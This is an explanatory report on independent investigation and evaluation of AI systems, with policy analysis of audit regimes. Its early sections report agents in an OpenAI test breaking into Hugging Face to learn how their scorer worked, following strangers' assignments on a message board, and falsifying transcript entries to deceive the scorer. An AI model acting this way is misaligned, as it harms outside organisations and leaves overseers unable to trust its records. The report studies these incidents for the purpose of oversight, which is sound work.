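When it had to give each agent one main motive, the model labelled about 60 per cent of them as seeking the scorer and about 30 per cent as seeking solutions or records. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another agent's records to learn how the scorer had handled them. The counts therefore only weakly support the conclusion. The agents' situation is better evidence, because an agent that already has the answer and is convinced that its task has no legitimate solution has little reason to steal a solution.

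Cotra later stated the conclusion more firmly, writing in a passage quoted by Platformer that most of the attacking agents were after information about the scorer, not answer keys. The report's "seemed" fits the evidence better. The report expresses less confidence about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

Investigators could more confidently rule out another possible cause, that the agents did not know they were breaking a rule. The instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw, and agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One refused to take part. Another went ahead, reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that tried to. Clearer instructions would therefore probably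 have made little difference.

#### Falsified records

At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, contained entries falsified by agents. In the cases the investigators found, the agents were testing the technique on a small scale, and the false entries were obvious. When the agents explained their interest in altering transcripts, they wrote about deceiving the scorer, never about deceiving people. They showed no interest in altering their written reasoning, which is fortunate because the finding on their motive relies on that reasoning.

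The true number is probably higher than 96, because the search that found those cases missed at least one, by the agent that had started the message board. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsification entirely, and the investigators learned of it only on their third visit. More skilful falsification would be harder to detect, but the investigators doubt that it occurred on a large scale, because they would expect to have also seen attempts of intermediate skill. Their argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the agents improved gradually and left their intermediate attempts in the transcripts.

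The inquiry found falsified evidence in the main record it depended on. In October, according to its list of updates, METR published a post arguing that developers should treat the tools for observing AI systems as security-critical infrastructure.

#### What the inquiry left out

The agreement excluded events before and after the attack, including the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training from May onwards and their compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. It also excluded whether the agents had attacked other organisations for unrelated reasons, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned repairs would work.

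The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training either. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers on the board, but nobody outside the company could follow this up. Without the research model, the investigators could not change a condition and observe the effect. In terms of the six steps, they secured most of the surviving evidence, established a sequence of events and weighed rival causes, but could not test those causes on the main model or trace them into its training.

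### Whether the inquiry was independent

Critics argue that an inquiry on these terms cannot be independent. OpenAI chose the period to be examined, agreed the questions, controlled the evidence and could remove non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, although the investigators' private report contained more than a hundred. It also commented on the report's emphasis and tone. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and has no obvious reason to belittle its work, told the New York Times that the inquiry covered only a small part of the events and "arguably not even the most important parts". He considers the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure more important for judging how severe the incident was.

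Khlaaf, the safety engineer who distinguishes value alignment from safety, rejects the need for such restrictions. She points out in The Indian Express that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the manufacturers also care about intellectual property. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident had OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with specialists such as METR.

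The investigators provide some of the best evidence for the critics. They say in a footnote that they knew their conduct might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their substantive claims. Air crash investigators with a legal right to the wreckage do not have to consider whether the airline will invite them again.

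The main argument for the inquiry is what it made public. The Indian Express describes the inquiry's 91-page report as the most comprehensive account of the incident at that point. OpenAI's own 38-page report, released the same day, covered the whole two months but in less depth. The outside investigators corrected the account of the motive, counted the participants, disclosed that agents had falsified records, and showed how rarely any agent had thought of telling a person. Few of these findings were favorable to OpenAI. The investigators also state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so, and they got two more visits by insisting on describing the gaps in their data.

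The report's account of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July deserves considerable trust, because the investigators tested whether the transcripts were complete and much of what they found was unwelcome to their host. The report is weaker evidence for claims that a behaviour was rare or absent, such as the claim that the agents seldom tried to deceive people, because these claims depend on an unreliable reader. It gives a regulator almost no evidence about whether OpenAI has fixed the problem, because the investigation's terms excluded that question.

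### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

On 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a more ambitious plan. According to The Decoder's summary, AI companies would log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, and independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. By the time it published the plan, METR had documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

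Investigators would first establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents reasoned, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause of the behaviour, including whether particular training runs had reinforced it, and assess whether the developer's countermeasures would remove that cause.

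This would require four kinds of access:

- running every model involved, to see whether the behaviour recurs in similar situations
- complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident
- interviews with staff
- searches of the training data by a language model, for example to count similar incidents during training.

Investigators could have tested the finding on motive directly by running the research model, because the rival motives predict different results. They could place copies of the model in a simulated version of the test, change the information the copies have about the scorer, and count how many attack a simulated Hugging Face.

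| What the agents learn | If they want to understand the scorer | If they want task solutions | If they want access for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly how the scorer works | Fewer attacks | Little change | Little change |
| Any correct answer will count, however they got it | Fewer attacks | Fewer attacks | Little change |

The experiment has its own problems. The model might recognise that it was in a simulation, and the investigator would have to make sure that no copy of it could reach a real company. OpenAI says that it deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and restricted research access to it. OpenAI presumably still has a copy, so a later investigator with sufficient authority could run the experiment.

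For more thorough investigations, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers retrain the model without part of its training data. An investigator could remove the exercises that rewarded collaboration between agents and check whether the new model still follows instructions from strangers. If it did, those exercises were not necessary for the behaviour, though they might still have contributed to it.

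METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower first inquiries could publish the basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI is best understood as a first inquiry of this kind. Six of its seven questions closely resemble those in METR's plan, but it left out the parts of the plan about wider patterns, more severe conduct and origins in training.

Anthropic's agents had also broken into outside organisations during tests, so they would be obvious candidates for the full procedure. METR's list of updates in late November 2026 contained no investigation of those incidents, but this proves little because the list also omitted the Hugging Face report. The list did include reviews of the misalignment and automated research sections of Anthropic's August risk report. It also included a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents, in which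 a METR employee and a Redwood employee found several new vulnerabilities. Such work may reduce the chance of another incident, but it does not explain the earlier ones.

### Cruise's account of the San Francisco crash

Regulators who have to rely on a company's account can miss the most important part of an accident. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but ran her over before stopping. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph while she was trapped underneath.

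The human driver had caused the first collision, and the robotaxi had little time to avoid the second. But the robotaxi then moved again, and engineers who reviewed the data for Cruise found that its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which it was designed to clear the road. A reasonable rule about keeping out of the way led to danger when the software misclassified the situation, as also happened with Waymo's cars at school buses.

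Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when the company began to brief officials. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise showed it video only up to the first stop and did not mention any further movement. The department learned of the movement from another government agency and then obtained the full recording. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct found that the company had tried to play it all, that connection problems probably interfered, and that staff relied on the video to show the dragging instead of mentioning it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging.

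The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company soon took its whole American fleet off the road. It recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision. The fines came later:

| Authority | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million |
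| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 |

In the last case, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and prosecutors agreed to defer the charge. The fines were small for a company in which General Motors had invested billions of dollars. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

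A regulator with the car's data could have discovered the omission within minutes, because the speed log would have recorded the car moving again after it stopped. The investigators at OpenAI made a similar check when they compared messages with transcripts and found that most of the attack was missing. They needed an invitation to do this, whereas Cruise was legally required to report its crash truthfully, and authorities could punish it for failing to. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face attack did not trigger California's reporting requirement for advanced AI, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk.

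## Legal powers, independence and the final verdict

An assessor with legal powers can demand answers, while one who works by agreement may avoid asking questions that could end the agreement. To judge a verdict, readers therefore need to know what the assessor could demand, who paid for the work and who could stop its publication.

### What assessors may demand

Under the EU's AI Act, national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, oversee "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software for screening job applicants. Article 74 entitles them to full access to a system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data. Article 21 also gives them any automatic logs the provider holds. A ranking of duties like Waymo's would be easiest to find in the source code, but Article 74 grants access to that only on a reasoned request, if the authority needs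 it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and the data, documents and tests have proved insufficient.

The European Commission supervises general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 and 92, it can request documents and information from developers. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, through a network connection or with the source code. It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

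The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review. The Act leaves cars almost entirely to the EU's vehicle approval rules, so the powers it grants would be of little use to someone investigating a robotaxi.

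The NTSB covers only transport, but it has strong powers there. Federal law lets its investigators enter an accident site, inspect related records, processes and facilities, and compel evidence by subpoena. It can investigate even when no one has been injured, as its school-bus inquiry shows. It can recommend changes but not require them. Courts may not use its reports in civil suits for damages, so companies have one less reason to obstruct it.

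Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for similar inspectors, who can enter premises, require information and take evidence away, but whose job is not to assign blame. The Act also lets the regulator act against a company whose car does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, such as making an illegal pass, even if nobody is hurt. The government plans to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027.

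American states have mostly passed laws about auditors instead of giving inspectors new powers. Kalkar and colleagues summarise the laws. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets organisations with proven expertise and independence apply to the state to be designated as verification bodies, but no developer has to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register by 2029. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers of the most advanced AI to undergo a yearly independent audit of catastrophic risk from 2028. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require such an assessment every six months.

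| Authority or law | What it can obtain | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU market surveillance authorities | Documents, data sets, logs; source code as a last resort | Duties postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| European Commission | Documents, information and its own model evaluations | August 2026 |
| NTSB | Entry, records and testimony after transport accidents | In force |
| British inspectors | Entry, information and physical evidence | Planned for 2027 |
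| California's SB-53 | Reports of critical safety incidents from developers | January 2026 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A yearly audit of catastrophic risk | 2028 |

An Illinois auditor could meet every legal requirement without finding out whether a refund agent rewards customers who make threats. European legal powers are, in theory, the most useful for evaluating value alignment in everyday uses. However, a shop's refund agent is probably not a high-risk system, and the Commission's powers apply to the model inside the agent rather than to the agent itself.

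### Incidents that injure nobody

Suppose an agent under test breaks into another company's servers, and nobody is hurt. Most of these laws do not clearly cover the event.

| Rule | Does it cover the break-in? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU reporting duty for the most powerful general-purpose models | Possibly | Serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental-rights law is enough, but testing before release is exempt |
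| EU reporting duty for high-risk systems | Probably not | It covers only listed uses and regulated products |
| NTSB and British inspectors | No | They investigate transport |
| California's SB-53 | Probably not | It requires injury, catastrophic harm or a special kind of deception |
| Illinois's audits | Not before 2028 | They concern catastrophic risk |

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face case were copies of an unreleased model, so the Act's reporting duty might have applied to only one agent in twenty. Where the duty does apply, developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

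SB-53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no injury and occurs when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue that agents planning to deceive OpenAI's scorer came close to the fourth kind, but Goyal and colleagues concluded that the attack did not trigger the law.

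Older laws can fill part of the gap. If the refund agent opens a stranger's order history, European data protection law may require the shop to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours. The authority can demand the relevant records and enter the premises. It may be the best-equipped public investigator of such an agent, though its remit covers only personal data.

A state can also sue, as California did when it filed suit against OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit lets the state seek documents that OpenAI would not have volunteered, but it comes after the event and its purpose is to establish liability. No public body investigates incidents involving software agents the way the NTSB investigates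 transport accidents.

### Who chooses, pays and publishes

Experimental evidence supports the common suspicion that assessors are less reliable when the companies they assess choose and pay them. Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year field experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories hired their own pollution auditors, as usual. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Auditors hired by the factories tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The randomly assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

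The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the central fund contributed. It also concerned chimneys, which can be measured again. A verdict on value alignment depends more on judgement, and a lenient verdict is harder to expose.

On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter asks AI companies to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work on a developer's premises with access close to an employee's. It says these evaluators should have full editorial control and should not be owned by a leading AI company, receive payment that depends on their findings, or have "other significant commercial business" with the companies they assess. The letter allows redactions only for a limited time and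 for reasons such as security and privacy, and asks for funding that would continue after an unfavourable report.

The same day, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead work that includes testing models and assessing their alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly but thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

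Accenture also sells Anthropic's products. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic describes teams that combine Accenture's industry knowledge with its Claude models, and a joint product for corporate IT heads. This relationship seems significant, so the arrangement appears to breach the letter's condition. Pooled funding would not solve this problem, because Accenture would still lose sales if its evaluators damaged Claude's reputation.

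METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic is discussing a role for it that METR would fund itself. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR also reviewed Claude Opus 5.5 without payment. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, while METR approved the final text. METR examined whether the model could speed up AI research and explicitly did not assess its alignment, so it would be misleading to cite the review as evidence about the model's values.

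The letter points to AEF-1, a standard from the same forum, as a model for terms of engagement. Joe Bak-Coleman, who studies the field's funding, argues that the evaluators' own rules in this standard are too weak. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines a founder who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. His sister offers him a well-paid job while he is evaluating her company. Bak-Coleman contends that AEF-1 would allow this because its employment check misses recent jobs and pending offers. The standard also cannot stop a company from using future access as a reward.

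These are serious gaps in the rules, although an imaginary family is not evidence that any real evaluator has softened a finding. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) adds real cases of people who have moved between AI companies, evaluators and the charities that fund them. But many evaluators learned the job through such moves, so the field would lose much of its expertise if hiring from industry were banned. It would lose less with a waiting period between jobs, which a well-drafted rule could impose in both directions.

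### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Restriction or tie |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models subvert human control, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI approves in advance which staff it may interview |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | It may not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
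| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

Two pilots of embedded evaluation are longer than the six-day Hugging Face inquiry. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a four-month pilot with a team of six, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* announces one of six weeks. Apollo is also allowed to explain publicly what limited its work, a right it calls essential.

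Critics compare these terms with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessing team. The magazine is not neutral, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, makes a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She notes that no assessor can read Slack, the company's internal messaging system, and that only two seem free to talk to employees.

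OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to interview people not on the approved list.

Under Apollo's terms, quoted by the newsletter thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what an employee says in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an employee said that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo might establish this from the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This is better than silence, but readers might not learn what OpenAI refused to confirm.

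Employees may also be reluctant to talk. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with the Hugging Face report, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration. All three regard the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

The pilots can still produce good evidence on the questions they cover. Apollo will see training data and unreleased models, which testers of the finished product never see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. But none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, and a company that sets the scope of each assessment can leave the same question out of all of them.

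An evaluator's independence also depends on who can dismiss it, and on what grounds. The voluntary agreements last only as long as the company consents. The law allows the president to remove a member of the NTSB only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Even this protection is not absolute. In 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, who then sued.

### When public bodies should do the work

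A government could avoid many of these conflicts by employing the assessors itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines when governments do so. It compares nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European, including those for aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear plants and company accounts.

Public bodies were more involved where the possible harm to outsiders was severe and uncertain, where the audit required sensitive information, and where checking a company's claims was expensive. In aviation, these bodies help develop the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body checks the auditors. Market structure also mattered, because an agency can inspect a few large firms more easily than thousands of small ones.

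Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into three steps. A government first asks how critical the audit is, then who has or could build the staff, skills and access, and finally which type of auditor fits. For advanced AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private auditors under public supervision could handle black-box tests, company governance and most security reviews.

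The study describes what governments do but does not measure whether it works. It also covers only nine cases and uses rough indicators, such as counts of news results for public concern. The recommendation is still plausible, because outsiders would find a commercial tie hardest to notice in the tests that require the most secrets. For the refund agent, the three steps would probably favour a private auditor, since the harm is modest and thousands of shops might need one.

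Private auditors also need supervision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms. This non-profit body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. The paper also proposes standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.

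### From evidence to a conclusion

Whoever does the work ends up with a pile of test results, documents and interviews, and has to say what they jointly support. Safety engineers organise such material in an assurance case, a structured argument that connects a claim about a system to the evidence for it. The evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. State the main claim and its evaluation boundary.
2. Split it into smaller claims that would together make it true.
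3. Attach evidence to each smaller claim, with the method and the access behind it.
4. Look for ways in which the evidence could be as it is and the claim still false.
5. Set the confidence in the main claim no higher than that in the weakest claim it needs.

The last step follows from probability. A main claim that holds only when A, B and C are all true cannot be more probable than the least probable of them. If an evaluator is 99 per cent sure of A, 95 per cent sure of B and 60 per cent sure of C, they can be at most 60 per cent sure of the main claim.

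There is also a lower limit. The chance that at least one of the three is false cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances of being false, which is 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.46. So

0.54 ≤ P(A and B and C) ≤ 0.60

A further thousand tests of A could raise the lower limit by one percentage point but would not change the upper limit, so an evaluator with a week left should spend it on C. The percentages are judgements, and two evaluators may choose different ones, but if they write them down, a regulator can see where they disagree.

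### The AI Assurance Levels

A regulator who reads several assessments also needs a quick way to compare how much each assessor had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most advanced AI. An audit at a low level relies heavily on what the company provides, and audits at higher levels assume less and cover more of the company.

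| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the audit can address | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information the company supplies | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best current practice; proposed as the baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
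| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | The same range, even if the company tries to deceive | Not yet feasible |

The level measures confidence in the audit, not the quality of the company, so a careful developer could have an AAL-1 audit while a reckless one undergoes an AAL-2 audit and fails. OpenAI's four pilots probably fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2, because the assessors see much non-public material but each examines a limited subject on agreed terms.

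A long stay does not by itself raise the level. An assessor who spends four months with files the company selected still relies on that selection, unless they test whether it is complete, as the Hugging Face investigators did.

Brundage and colleagues would use three kinds of checks to catch changes that invalidate a finding: periodic in-depth reviews of matters that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions; new reviews after major releases or incidents; and automated monitoring between reviews.

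### A narrow verdict on the refund agent

Suppose the shop wants a verdict that its refund agent gives no advantage to customers who make threats. The evaluator randomly selects 3,000 emails from the past month, all in English and about claims under $100. She makes two versions of each, one with a threat and one without, and the agent decides both the same way every time. By the rule of three, she can be 95 per cent confident that threats change at most one decision in 1,000 among such emails.

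These are good tests, but the supplier of the language model refuses to show its training data or reward rules, and the evaluator has no other evidence about how the agent handles emails unlike those in the sample. The confidence figures below are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion matches what customers expect | Interviews with customers and staff | 95% |
| Threats rarely change decisions on emails like those in the sample | 3,000 pairs without a change | 95% |
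| The agent behaves the same way in real use | Real emails as test material; payment records with the same pattern | 90% |
| The agent has learned no exception for other kinds of email | None | 50% |

The broad verdict, that threats bring no advantage in any email the agent may receive, needs all four claims. Its probability lies between 30 and 50 per cent, so the evaluator should not issue it. A verdict about emails like those in the sample needs only the first three, and its probability lies between 80 and 90 per cent. She could word it like this:

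> In English emails about claims under $100, like those received last month, threats change at most one refund decision in 1,000. This upper limit is based on 3,000 paired tests, with 95 per cent statistical confidence. The evaluator is 80 to 90 per cent confident overall, after allowing for doubts about the criterion and behaviour in real use. The supplier withheld its training data and reward rules, so this finding gives no assurance about other kinds of email. The finding lapses if the shop or its supplier changes the model, the instructions, the refund budget or the order in which the agent receives emails.

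Access to the data could have broadened the verdict. If a search of the practice conversations had turned up 2,000 simulated customers claiming to be journalists, a type absent from the shop's sample, the evaluator could have tested the agent on 300 emails from customers making that claim. If threats made no difference there either, and nothing else in the data looked suspicious, she might have raised the fourth figure to 85 per cent. The broad verdict would then have had a probability of 65 to 85 per cent. If the agent had paid the journalists who made threats and stalled the rest, she would have found the fault.

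A regulator can still use the narrow verdict by approving the agent only for the uses the verdict covers. The payment server can send every claim above $100 to a clerk, and a simple check can do the same for emails in other languages. Excluding unusual emails is harder because some software has to recognise them, so the regulator might also require a monthly sample of the agent's decisions. The regulator decides how high the probability must be, because that depends on the harm a wrong approval would do.

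An accident investigator's conclusion takes the same form but concerns the past. In the earlier case of the stranger's order history, the investigator should name the missing receipt as the probable trigger, state that the origin of the habit is undetermined, and say which records would settle it.

### False reassurance, scarce experts and delay

The public may overlook careful wording. A shop will want to advertise that an independent expert has cleared its agent, and few customers will read about the excluded emails. The underlying science is also weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to ensure that results reveal much beyond the settings tested.

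An assurance case built to justify a conclusion that everyone already accepts will usually reach that conclusion, even if it is wrong. Britain's Nimrod surveillance aircraft had a safety case of this kind. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway after some 30 years of flying, and had treated the work as paperwork.

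The evaluator can reduce this danger by assigning a colleague to attack the argument and publishing unfavourable findings as readily as favourable ones. A regulator can forbid companies to advertise a verdict without stating its limits. These measures do not remove the danger, but refusing to assess systems would leave the public with only the developer's own assurances, which have the same weakness and a stronger motive behind them. The objection is strongest against a bare pass mark or seal, which regulators should avoid.

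Qualified people are a tighter constraint. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction needs hundreds of public staff to audit advanced AI, and that reviewing a single threat may take up to a dozen auditors. Reviewing eight threats at each of five developers at the same time would therefore take up to 480 people (5 × 8 × 12). At the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses complex products directly, more than 70 per cent of auditing team staff are technical specialists, and AI companies compete for the same skills.

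AI tools can do some of the reading, but the inquiry at OpenAI showed that they miss a lot. A regulator would do better to reserve its scarce experts for white-box work and severe risks, keep a pool of accredited outsiders for busy periods, and leave routine checks to private auditors. Consortia help when no single organisation knows enough about both the model and the setting. The shortage of experts also strengthens the case for pooled funding, since otherwise they will go to the companies that pay most. In the first few years, though, some systems will probably get a less thorough review than their risks warrant.

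Delaying deployment for a review can also harm the people the review is meant to protect. Suppose a robotaxi fleet would prevent two serious crashes a month compared with the drivers it replaces. A three-month review then allows six crashes that the fleet would have prevented. If the review has a 5 per cent chance of finding a fault that would otherwise cause 200 crashes before anyone noticed, it prevents ten crashes on average, which justifies the delay. If the chance is only 2 per cent, it prevents four on average, fewer than the delay allows. These numbers are invented, and in practice nobody knows the probability in advance, which is one reason to start with a small fleet, where a hidden fault can do less harm.

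Much of the delay also comes from starting the evaluation late. An embedded evaluator who follows a model through training can finish soon after the developer does, and a record of changes lets the evaluator recheck only what an update could affect.
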